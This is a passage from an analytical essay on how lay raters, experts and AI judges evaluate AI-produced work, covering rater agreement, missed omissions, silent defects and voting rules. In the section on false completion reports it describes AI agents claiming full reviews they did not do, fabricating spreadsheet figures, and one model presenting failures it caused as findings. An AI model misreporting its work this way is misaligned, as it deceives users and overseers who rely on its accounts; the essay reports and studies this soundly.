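Noise does not explain this. The workers agreed with each other at 0.48 to 0.51 on every criterion, and on relevance they agreed more than the experts did. If five workers and three experts were judging the same kind of relevance, the earlier formula predicts that their medians would agree at about 0.74, but they agreed at only 0.06. When Haldar and Hockenmaier compared individual workers with individual experts instead, agreement was higher on relevance, at 0.247, and lower on the other criteria. The formula predicts about 0.44 for individuals on relevance. The gap between predicted and actual agreement is smaller in this comparison, but extra workers would be unlikely to close it in either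 one.

The negative values are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look, because alpha counts a difference in level as disagreement. The experts' median score for fluency was 5 on 86% of the summaries, while the workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion. A worker who gave each summary one point less than the experts did would rank them in the same order and could still get a negative alpha. Similarly, one of the AI judges in the 2026 study had an alpha of −0.38 with the experts on fluency, even though its more detailed scores had a modest positive correlation (0.25) with the experts' ranking. A difference in level may also have lowered the workers' alpha on fluency. On relevance, however, the two groups' average scores were similar, so a difference in level can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

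#### One opinion in four boxes

A better explanation is that the workers did not treat the four criteria as separate questions. A worker who gave a summary a high score on one criterion usually gave it high scores on the others too. Haldar and colleagues calculated how closely each group's scores on one criterion matched its scores on another, and found an average alpha of 0.45 for the workers and 0.05 for the experts. The experts' average was low even though they tended to give similar scores for coherence and relevance, and for consistency and fluency.

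The difference matters most when a summary is good in one way and bad in another. In one example from the dataset, a newspaper reported that Paul Merson, a columnist, had criticised the footballer Andros Townsend for coming on with seven minutes left in a match. In the summary, Merson himself came on. The experts' median scores were 3 for fluency and 1 for consistency. A rater who bases all four scores on one overall impression can't show that the sentences are passable but the facts are wrong.

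The lay raters were wrong about consistency, because the article shows who came on. Anyone willing to compare the summary with the article could have caught the error without expertise, but the raters needed the patience to check and a reason to judge truth separately from the other criteria. For relevance, the case that they were wrong is weaker. Two people can understand an article equally well and disagree about which details belong in a summary, and the experts themselves agreed least on this criterion.

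The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the workers. In the original study, which calculated alpha differently, the experts agreed less after their first round of ratings than the workers did (0.41 versus 0.49). The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 only after a second round, in which they could correct their scores. The workers had no similar round, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from expertise and how much from the chance to reconsider.

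Another limitation is that the 16 systems came before current language models and made more obvious mistakes. Obvious mistakes are probably easier for lay raters to catch, which makes their results here more worrying. But clumsy sentences, which are less common in today's summaries, may have distracted the raters from the facts.

AI judges again came closer to the experts than the crowd did. The two models in the 2026 study reached alphas between 0.47 and 0.65 on coherence, consistency and relevance. Like the experts, they gave noticeably different scores for different criteria, but they did not group the criteria the same way.

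### Data that would separate error, taste and noise

In most of these studies, each person judged an item once and was never asked what they would have said under other conditions. A few additions to an ordinary rating study would make the explanations easier to tell apart.

| What the researcher does | If the cause is noise | If the cause is taste | If the cause is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds more raters of the same kind | The gap shrinks | The gap stays | The gap stays |
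| Asks the same person again weeks later | The answer often changes | The answer usually stays | The answer usually stays |
| Shows the rater the relevant fact | The answer changes at random | The answer usually stays | The answer moves towards the experts' |

Asking lay raters the same question twice is especially useful when they hardly agree with each other. Low agreement can mean that they are guessing or that they hold firm but different opinions. A kappa of 0.08, like that of the general readers in the fiction study, means that two readers choose the same passage about 54% of the time. If each reader repeated their own choice only 55% of the time, they were close to guessing. If they repeated it 90% of the time, their preferences were stable, and a company that averaged their votes would be averaging real differences of opinion.

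Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing collections of human ratings don't show whether the same person would rate the same item the same way again. They did measure this for AI judges, by running three models three times on the same material. When choosing the better of two conversations, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. People might be more or less consistent. Asking them again costs more than rerunning a model, and they may remember their first answer, so the researcher would have to wait or mix the repeated items in with many others.

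Showing raters a relevant fact is the most direct way to test whether they made an error, but it is easy to do badly. Chakrabarty and Dhillon came close to this test when they told 21 of their writers that they had preferred AI passages to human ones and asked for their reactions. One writer admitted to having looked mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. These doubts may have come from embarrassment at having chosen a machine rather than from discovering an error, because the writer had learned only who wrote the passage and nothing new about the text itself.

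A cleaner version would involve neither the author nor the experts. The researcher could underline the clichés in a passage, or mark the sentence in which a supportive reply takes the user's side, and ask the lay rater to judge again. For the market report, it would be enough to show the rater the source of the market-size figure beside the page that uses it. The rater should not hear what the experts concluded, because many people would defer to them without seeing what was wrong. Some raters will also change their answers just because they were asked to look again, so the researcher could give half of them a sentence with nothing wrong in it to reread, and compare how many in each group change their minds.

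## Detecting unfinished or broken work

A researcher who suspects that lay raters have missed a false sentence can point to it and ask them to judge again, but can't do this with a missing page because there is no text to point to. An employee could read all twelve pages of the bicycle maker's report carefully and still not notice that it gives prices for only three of the five competitors.

Broken work can be hard to detect for a similar reason. A *silent defect* is a fault with no visible sign, such as a spreadsheet formula that skips the last row but still returns a believable total. To find it, a reviewer has to think of a check that nothing on the page suggests.

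### Why people overlook missing parts

*Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, reprint) describes the classic 1978 experiment on missing parts. The experiment used a diagram, called a fault tree, of reasons why a car might not start. The tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches.

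One group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. People who saw the full tree put about 39 of the 100 cases on those three branches and 8 under "all other problems". With the three branches gone, "all other problems" should have risen to about 47, but it rose only to 14. People assigned most of the missing cases to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43.

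These people even had a box for anything the diagram left out, which a market report doesn't provide. Car mechanics did better, but they still moved only about half as many cases to "all other problems" as they should have. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

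Using the work may reveal gaps that reading it does not. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) cites a finding that evaluators of software designs had much more trouble noticing missing features on paper mock-ups than in running prototypes, perhaps because people who use a prototype get stuck when they need a feature that isn't there. Similarly, an employee who tried to use the report to price the Porto shop's bikes against each competitor's would probably discover the gap sooner than one asked whether the report was good.

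### False reports of completion

A rater who doesn't know what is missing might rely on the AI's own account of its work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how far such accounts can be trusted. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, gives AI agents five review jobs, such as checking the code of a payment service before release. The agents have to review every file and describe how they did it. All the files for a job fit within the amount of text each model can handle at once.

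Smyth and colleagues compared the agents' accounts with records of what they had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user by claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

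The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could see what the skipped reading cost.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

An agent's claim to have completed its review was weak evidence that it had. The claim was false for 409 agents and could have been true for at most 366, the number that had read something from every file, so at least 53% of such claims were false.

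Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone had to look further. Many of these runs came from a job with unusually well-hidden defects in mathematical proofs. Differences in difficulty between jobs may also explain part of the gap between 58.2% and 32.4%. But skipping files clearly mattered, because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it and only 1.8% of the time when they had not.

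In a separate experiment with six models, telling the main agent to share the work with helper agents produced more complete reviews. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. The percentages therefore don't apply to AI work in general. Still, the agents could have completed every job, unlike the impossible coding tasks that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing.

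An agent can also hide unfinished work by making up results. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. A reviewer looking for empty cells would have found none. Comparing one row with its bill would probably have exposed the made-up numbers, and most office workers could do that if they thought of it.

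### Programmers looking for silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with some training notice silent defects. Its 36 participants, who all had at least basic knowledge of Python, each had an AI agent write six short functions. Two functions were correct. Two failed an automatic check, and a comment beside the failed check explained the problem. The other two passed the check but contained a silent defect. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functions.

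Participants readily noticed visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The share was 16.7% for beginners, 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a success. A company would learn very little about which work to check again by asking its reviewers how sure they were.

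Participants made an effort beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of them did the wrong thing. One function was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, and the agent's version ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't understand what the evidence meant. In four more, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants most often struggled with choosing what to check, and the same difficulty makes a missing branch or a missing competitor hard to notice.

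Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although they presumably spent some of the extra time making the repair. After they saw their results at the halfway point, the share of defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

Participants' suspicion seemed to fade quickly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, reviewers may be least alert when an AI system usually does good work.

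The participants were all programmers working alone on short tasks, so the study did not test lay raters or panels. Someone who can't read code would probably do worse than the beginners.

### Professionals who missed flaws in their own work

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied a vaguer task. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company, including data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute.

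Left to itself, the agent tended to do this in a circle. It might, for example, label people who worked long hours as likely to leave, and then train a model to predict that label from their working hours. Such a model can appear more than 90% accurate, but it has only rediscovered the rule that produced the label. Fifteen participants ended up with a trained model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the eleven people responsible noticed it. They included four of the six data-science experts who had trained a model and seven of the nine novices. (Ma and colleagues sorted people into experts and novices by their own ratings of their experience.)

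Two novices asked AI agents to check the work. Both handed in complete work but missed the circularity. In general, completeness was a poor guide to understanding. Participants who could explain their analysis well had finished about 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for those who couldn't. A manager who chose the most complete work would therefore often have chosen the people least able to explain it.

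The same professionals then reviewed a plan and a finished analysis without using AI. The analysis was about which employees used an AI assistant and how that use related to their meetings and email. Ma and colleagues had planted eight flaws.

| Planted flaw | Noticed by (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Drops employees who don't use the assistant | 14 |
| Measures use in only one way | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 12 |
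| Uses an unsuitable chart for managers | 8 |
| Treats an arbitrary cut-off as a conclusion | 5 |
| Chart scale makes tiny differences look large | 3 |
| Code doesn't do what the text says | 0 |
| Never states that the analysis found no relationship | 0 |

Participants could spot the first five flaws by reading the text, but had to compare a claim with the evidence to spot the last three. The first five were also easier to catch because they appeared in both documents, which gave participants two chances to notice them. In the finished analysis alone, the difference was smaller but still present, with 2 to 9 people noticing each of the first five and 0 to 3 noticing each of the others.

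The first and last flaws are both omissions. Readers could see in the text that the non-users would be dropped, and could object to it, but nothing indicated that a result was missing. The correlations were about −0.005, which means practically no relationship, but the written interpretation covered only what a high or a negative correlation would mean. Nobody pointed out that it left out the actual finding.

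### Let one flag trigger a check

If most reviewers miss a fault, a majority vote will usually miss it too. An alternative is the any-flag rule, which sends the work to someone who can check it properly if even one reviewer objects.

This example assumes five independent reviewers who each detect a defect 39.4% of the time, the rate in the programming study, and object to 10% of sound work. Condorcet's formula gives the majority's detection rate. A rule that flags work when any reviewer objects misses the defect only if all five reviewers miss it, which happens with probability 0.606⁵, or about 8%.

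| Rule | Defects caught | Sound work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 39% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 31% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 92% | 41% |

Suppose a company has 100 market reports, of which 20 are faulty. Under the majority rule, it checks about 7 reports, 6 of them faulty. Under the any-flag rule, it checks about 51, of which 18 are faulty. The company therefore makes 44 extra checks to find 12 more faulty reports, or between three and four checks for each one. Those checks are worth making if a faulty report could lead the company to open a shop in the wrong city, but not if the report is for a newsletter.

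The rule matters even more for weak reviewers. The beginners in the programming study resolved 2 of 12 defects. At that rate, a majority of five would catch about 4% of defects, while the any-flag rule would catch about 60%. A majority vote counts silence as approval, even though most beginners are silent because they haven't noticed a defect.

However, the 92% figure depends on reviewers missing defects independently of one another. The study gives good reason to doubt that they do, because the share of participants who resolved a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The next table applies the two rules to each task separately.

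| Silent defect | One reviewer | Majority of five | Any one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges two classes when one starts as the other ends | 8% | 1% | 35% |
| Drops members who attend a second class | 25% | 10% | 76% |
| Keeps a machine's first status instead of its latest | 33% | 21% | 87% |
| Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 45% | 42% | 95% |
| Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 50% | 50% | 97% |
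| Ignores refunds | 75% | 90% | nearly 100% |

The any-flag rule catches an average of about 82% of defects across the six tasks, not 92%, and the majority rule catches about 36%. Extra reviewers add little on the refund error, which almost any small group would find, and they still miss the timetable error most of the time. Only eleven or twelve people attempted each task, so the rate for each task is uncertain.

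Even the 82% figure depends on the assumption that reviewers given the same task fail independently. If all five rerun the same supplied example, the company is paying five people for one check. It would do better to ask one employee to check the competitors, another to trace the market-size figure and a third to plan the shop using only the report.

### The same formula in usability testing

Usability researchers have relied on the arithmetic of the any-flag rule for decades. They don't ask test users to vote on whether a website has a problem. They watch several people use it and combine everything that went wrong into one list. If each person reveals a given problem with probability *p*, then all *n* people miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected share of problems found is

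1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this curve to the results of 11 studies, and it mostly fit very well. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) gives 31% as the typical value of *p*. At that value, five users would find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of the problems. Nielsen recommended running many such small tests instead of one elaborate test.

In the 1993 paper, three groups inspected the design of a telephone banking system. On average, a single non-specialist found 22% of the known problems, a usability specialist 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of system 60%. According to the curve fitted to the non-specialists' results, four of them together would find about 46% of the known problems, slightly more than one usability specialist found alone. A vote among the same four people would have discarded most of their combined findings. But the curve covers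 only real problems, and someone still has to remove the false ones from the combined list.

The value of *p* varies widely around its average. For one large office program, *p* was only 12%, so five users would have found about 47% of the problems. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* criticises the formula's assumptions about how individuals differ in the problems they find. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) shows how much the choice of users can matter. Random groups of five, drawn from its 60 users, found between 55% and 99% of the problems. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%.

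A larger panel doesn't help if nobody can see the problem, because when *p* is zero, the formula gives zero for any *n*. The missing result in the study by Ma and colleagues may be close to that case. All 20 professionals missed it, but that doesn't prove everybody would. If 5% of people notice a flaw, a group of 20 would still miss it about 36% of the time. A panel of five would miss it 77% of the time, even under the any-flag rule.

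### Why a demonstrable flag is worth more than a vote

The any-flag rule also becomes less selective as the panel grows, because each extra person can raise a false alarm. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides realistic rates from experts checking an AI judge. The AI scored 12 teaching videos on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. The researchers then changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 12 people with teaching experience reviewed the scores and the AI's reasons. The reviewers were warned that the AI could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted.

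The experts rejected 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the wrong scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The researchers kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video, so the experts might well do worse on errors that take outside knowledge to spot. If the 12 experts' judgments were independent, the any-flag rule would catch nearly every planted error but would also flag 72% of the correct scores.

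Whether that is too many depends on how long each flag takes to check. One of the biology videos explained meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator said that cells copy their DNA during a stage called prophase I, but they copy it before meiosis begins. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error and explained it. A majority vote would have approved the video, but anyone with a biology textbook could have checked the flag in a minute.

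That flag was valuable because other people could test it. It didn't matter how many people had noticed the error, or that an AI had raised the flag. If someone had just voted against the video, its makers would have learned only that somebody was unhappy. Similarly, "the market-size figure covers all of Iberia, as its source shows" is more useful than four employees' approval of the bicycle report. "The report feels thin" may be just as true, but a specialist could spend an afternoon investigating that complaint without finding out what the employee meant.

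A company could ask reviewers to attach evidence to every flag. This would make false alarms quicker to dismiss, and some reviewers would find their own mistakes while looking for the evidence. But it would also silence some reviewers who have a correct suspicion they can't prove, so the company might let reviewers submit hunches separately and look at those when it has time.

Someone also has to understand the evidence and act on it. Five times in the programming study, participants misread proof of a defect. In the video study, experts changed their own scores only slightly more often when the AI's score was a planted error than when it was correct (21% versus 17%). Some faults are also only partly demonstrable. For instance, a reviewer can point to the sentence in which an emotional-support reply takes the user's side, but whether the sentence belongs there is a matter of judgment.

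It is also hard to prove that work is missing when the request was vague. An employee who objects that the report leaves out two competitors can easily prove that those companies exist and sell electric bikes in Portugal. To prove that the report is unfinished, she also needs evidence of a requirement to cover them, such as a checklist or a detailed request, but the company asked only for "a useful market report".

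## What counts as finished when the goal is vague

When one employee objects that the bicycle report leaves out two competitors, the four colleagues who approved it may have taken "a useful market report" to mean a short overview of demand, for which three competitors are enough. The vote doesn't show whether the five disagree about how good the report is or about what the request meant.

### Carelessness, readings and values

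Raters disagree for at least three reasons. Some are careless and skim the work or click the wrong button. Some read the request differently from their colleagues. Others understand the request the same way but hold different values. For example, one employee may think a report should warn managers about every risk, while another may think so many warnings would scare managers away from a good idea.

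Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for similar causes in 43,050 safety ratings from an existing dataset. 123 people had each judged the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke an AI into saying something harmful. The researchers fitted a few simple rules that predicted each person's verdicts, then compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' verdicts.

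Some people called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the AI replied safely. They were supposed to judge only the AI's reply, so the researchers count this as a misunderstanding of the task. Others objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions did not say whether changing the subject was acceptable, so either verdict was reasonable.

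Groups of raters also disagreed with each other. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The AI talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the AI's reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The cause is hard to identify because the rules describe patterns in a person's verdicts without explaining them. Someone who rejects every conversation with an abusive user may have misread the instructions, or may believe that an AI shouldn't be friendly to such a user. Oesterling and colleagues add that clarifying a vague instruction often means choosing between values. The cause still matters, because better training helps people who misunderstood the task and clearer wording helps when the instructions were vague, but when values differ, somebody has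 to decide whose values count.

### How a majority hides a second reading

Suppose five of the bicycle maker's employees carefully read four reports to judge them. Three think a useful report should say whether demand will grow, and two think it should help decide whether to open a shop in Porto.

| What the report contains | Three growth readers | Two shop readers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth forecast only | Accept | Reject | Accepts, 3–2 |
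| Porto rents and prices only | Reject | Accept | Rejects, 3–2 |
| Both | Accept | Accept | Accepts, 5–0 |
| Neither | Reject | Reject | Rejects, 5–0 |

The majority's verdicts exactly match those of the growth readers, and nobody could tell from them that a second reading exists. On average, a pair of the five employees agrees on 70% of the reports, which gives a kappa of 0.4. This makes the raters look mediocre, although none of them made a mistake.

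The individual votes are more informative because the same two people dissent both times, once because they are stricter than the majority and once because they are more lenient. Careless raters would be more likely to dissent on different reports. But the company can't tell from the votes whether the two misunderstood the request or care more about the shop, so it would have to ask them what they thought the report was for.

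Enlarging the panel doesn't solve the problem because, by Condorcet's arithmetic, a larger panel is more likely to choose the most popular reading of the request. If 55% of the staff are growth readers, they will form the majority on 59% of randomly chosen panels of five and on 84% of panels of 101. If the manager who wrote the request was thinking of the shop, the larger panel is more likely to approve the wrong report.

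### Should anyone keep the disagreement?

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement between raters is often information about the item, not a fault in the raters. They asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence said that, with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The answers for that sentence included both "treats" and "prevents". It implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't quite say so.

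A majority vote might give both sentences the same label and lose the difference between them. Asking experts wouldn't have avoided the problem, because medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. They also tended to mark relations they knew to be true but the sentence didn't express.

Many researchers have since adopted this view. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025, and they call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

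The case for a single answer is mostly practical. The company must either use the report or return it, and a developer who trains a model on votes usually needs one score for each output. In the formula that voting sites use, a 60–40 split gives the winner a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer can train on that score, but it doesn't show whether every rater was unsure and leaned slightly one way, or 60% firmly wanted one thing and 40% firmly wanted another.

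Keeping every opinion also preserves mistakes. If an employee approved the report without noticing that its market-size figure covers all of Iberia, their approval adds no valuable perspective. A sensible compromise is to act on one verdict but keep the individual votes, since nobody can reconstruct them from the verdict alone.

### Telling careless raters from real groups

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical method designed to filter out careless labels while keeping real differences between groups of raters. An earlier method, MACE, assumes that each item has one correct label, so raters who often disagree with the consensus look unreliable. NUTMEG lets each group have its own correct label for each item.

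The method assumes that rater *j* pays attention with probability θⱼ and then gives the label of their group, *T*. Otherwise, the rater follows a personal habit, such as always clicking "accept". The probability of answer *a* is therefore

P(*a*) = θⱼ × [1 if *a* = *T*, otherwise 0] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(*a*)

where ξⱼ(*a*) is how often this rater chooses *a* when not paying attention. The computer knows only the answers and who belongs to which group. It looks for the group labels, attention rates and habits that best explain those answers.

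Suppose salespeople pay attention 80% of the time and otherwise choose "accept" or "reject" at random. Each then gives the group's label 90% of the time. Three independent rejections of a report are 729 times as likely when the group's label is "reject" (0.9³) as when it is "accept" (0.1³). If only one salesperson rates the report and rejects it, the ratio is 9, so a careless click is a much more plausible explanation.

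In simulations with 150 raters, NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. When a group made up 30% of the raters, five ratings per item were enough to recover its labels with 92% accuracy, but a group of 10% would have needed more than 15. With five randomly chosen raters per item, about 59% of items get no rater from a 10% group.

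The simulated raters behaved as the method assumes, so real ratings are a harder test. Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how different demographic groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. Training on labels from NUTMEG predicted politeness ratings better than training on majority votes or on everyone's separate answers, but it made no significant difference for offensiveness. Aggregation generally helped with politeness, and even a plain majority vote often reduced noise, which supports those who worry about keeping every answer.

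The bicycle maker would struggle to use the method, because the method requires knowing the groups in advance. Growth readers and shop readers might be any age and work in any department. Ivey and colleagues suggest that grouping people by how they vote could work instead, but they didn't test this.

A more serious limitation is that NUTMEG separates consistent raters from inconsistent ones, but a group can be consistently wrong. If nobody in sales knows how to check a market-size figure and they all make the same mistake, it will look like the sales department's point of view.

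### When the experts disagree too

Expert labels can show whether lay raters are wrong only if the experts agree on the answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on texts from political science. People had to decide, for example, whether a speech at the United Nations treated climate change as a security issue. For each of two topics, the researchers picked the ten texts on which 13 AI models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Five specialists with doctorates labelled the texts on their own topic. Crowd workers and the three researchers, all doctoral students, also labelled the texts.

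| How often two people gave the same label | Texts on which AI models agreed | Texts on which AI models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |
| A specialist and a crowd worker | 68% | 66% |

With only two possible labels, people guessing at random would agree about half the time. On the difficult texts, the specialists agreed only slightly more often than that. The crowd workers agreed no less often on the difficult texts than on the easy ones, but their agreement on the easy texts was already low. Across all 14 topics in the study, however, crowd workers disagreed more on the texts that divided the AI models.

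The last row matters most for judging lay raters. On the easy texts, specialists agreed with each other far more often than with crowd workers, so many of the crowd workers' labels were probably wrong. On the difficult texts, a specialist agreed with a crowd worker slightly more often than with another specialist. A study that compares lay raters with a single expert would count many disagreements on difficult texts as lay errors, even though a second expert would have disagreed with the first just as often. However, the figures come from only two or three specialists per topic and 20 difficult texts in total.

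Some of this disagreement comes from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for another topic, agreement among the three students rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. That suggests the students had been reading the old rules differently. But Aroyo and Welty warn that detailed rules can also produce agreement by forcing people into choices they don't believe in.

Better rules may not be enough for work like the market report. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of making a small language model reproduce experts' scores for business proposals that computer systems had generated from patents. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry had scored the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Even the best method for each expert exactly matched only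 23% to 46% of the scores.

One method adjusted the model using a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's account of how they scored proposals made the results worse for seven of the nine experts. People may not be able to describe everything that goes into their judgments. The experts also wrote these accounts after scoring, so they may have described a tidier process than the one they used. But the model was a small one from 2024, and a better one might learn more from the same accounts.

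The experts didn't always agree with themselves either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 37.5% were one point higher and 25% were one point lower. The sample may have been tiny, since all three shares are multiples of one eighth. Still, a single point can decide whether a report passes.

### Who can accept the work?

Without an agreed standard of quality, a researcher can instead ask whether someone would accept the work, but the answer depends on who that person is.

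In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) judged AI work by whether a reasonable client would accept it. They gave AI agents freelance projects that professionals had already completed, such as animations, floor plans and games. Trained evaluators and subject experts compared the AI's work with the professional's, and a majority of three decided each case. The evaluators had to put aside their personal preferences. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, although newer agents may do much better.

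Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that some work, especially design, could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators' overall judgments agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. When evaluators had to say which of two AI results was better, or call it a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Evaluators may therefore find it harder to judge what a reasonable client would accept once more of the work is nearly good enough.

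The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) wrote in *We tried to automate Epoch* that if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes on every task.

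A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard.

Work can meet most of its requirements and still almost never be finished. If a report has ten requirements and an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why 65% at Epoch and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index could be consistent even without the differences in tasks and models.

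Some work has no client or employer to accept it. Suppose an AI agent tackles a research question that a team of scientists has already answered in unpublished work. Those scientists would know better than anyone what counts as an answer, but having their own results in mind might make them less receptive to a different approach.

Neither Epoch nor Mazeika and colleagues left the decision to untrained people. Lay raters would easily have caught some of the failures, such as a video on the Remote Labor Index that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. They would probably have missed others. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the test runs produced no answer, and then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who doesn't run such experiments could believe that claim.

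### When lay opinion is the goal

For some work, ordinary people's opinions are what matters. If the bicycle maker wants a funny story for its newsletter, the readers decide whether it is funny, even if a professor of literature disagrees. Experts can even be a misleading standard. Aroyo and Welty cite a study of video search in which only 14% of the tags that lay users searched for appeared in the professionals' vocabulary. A study of museum collections also found an overlap of 14%. Anyone who judged search terms by the professional vocabulary would have rejected most of the words the public uses.

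For other work, lay opinion is only a proxy for quality. One way to tell the two kinds of work apart is to ask whether the work could still be bad if every rater liked it. This is possible for a market report but hardly possible for a story meant purely to amuse its readers.

Readability is less clear-cut. Readers are the best judges of whether a page felt easy to read, so their opinion is the target if the company wants a pleasant report. But the company probably also wants its managers to understand the report, and people can think they understand something when they don't. A few questions about the content would test understanding better than a rating.

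Even a user's enjoyment can be a proxy for another goal. An AI reply that takes an upset user's side may comfort them at first but later damage a friendship. You could argue that adults should decide what comforts them and that experts shouldn't overrule them. You could also argue that the user wanted help with the friendship and can't yet know whether the reply gave it. Which view is right depends on what the service promised, and a rating collected right after the reply can't settle the question.

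When lay opinion is the target, the company still has to ask the right people. Five employees who like long reports are a poor guide to what busy managers find readable. An average can also describe a taste that few people share when raters agree as little as the general readers in the fiction study did. The bicycle maker needs one report, so it can't cater to each taste separately, as a publisher can by selling different books to different readers.

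If the manager who requested that report tells the employees before they vote that she is thinking of a shop in Porto, those who thought she was asking about growth can no longer outvote her by accident. The employees will still need a way to check the market-size figure.

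## What happens when AI is trained on lay approval

The panels described so far judged finished work, and their votes didn't change it. Now suppose the bicycle maker has an AI system write 100 versions of the market report and keeps the one its employees rate highest. Their ratings then determine which report the managers read. If the developer also trains the system on ratings like these, the ratings affect its future reports too.

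### Picking the best of 100 drafts

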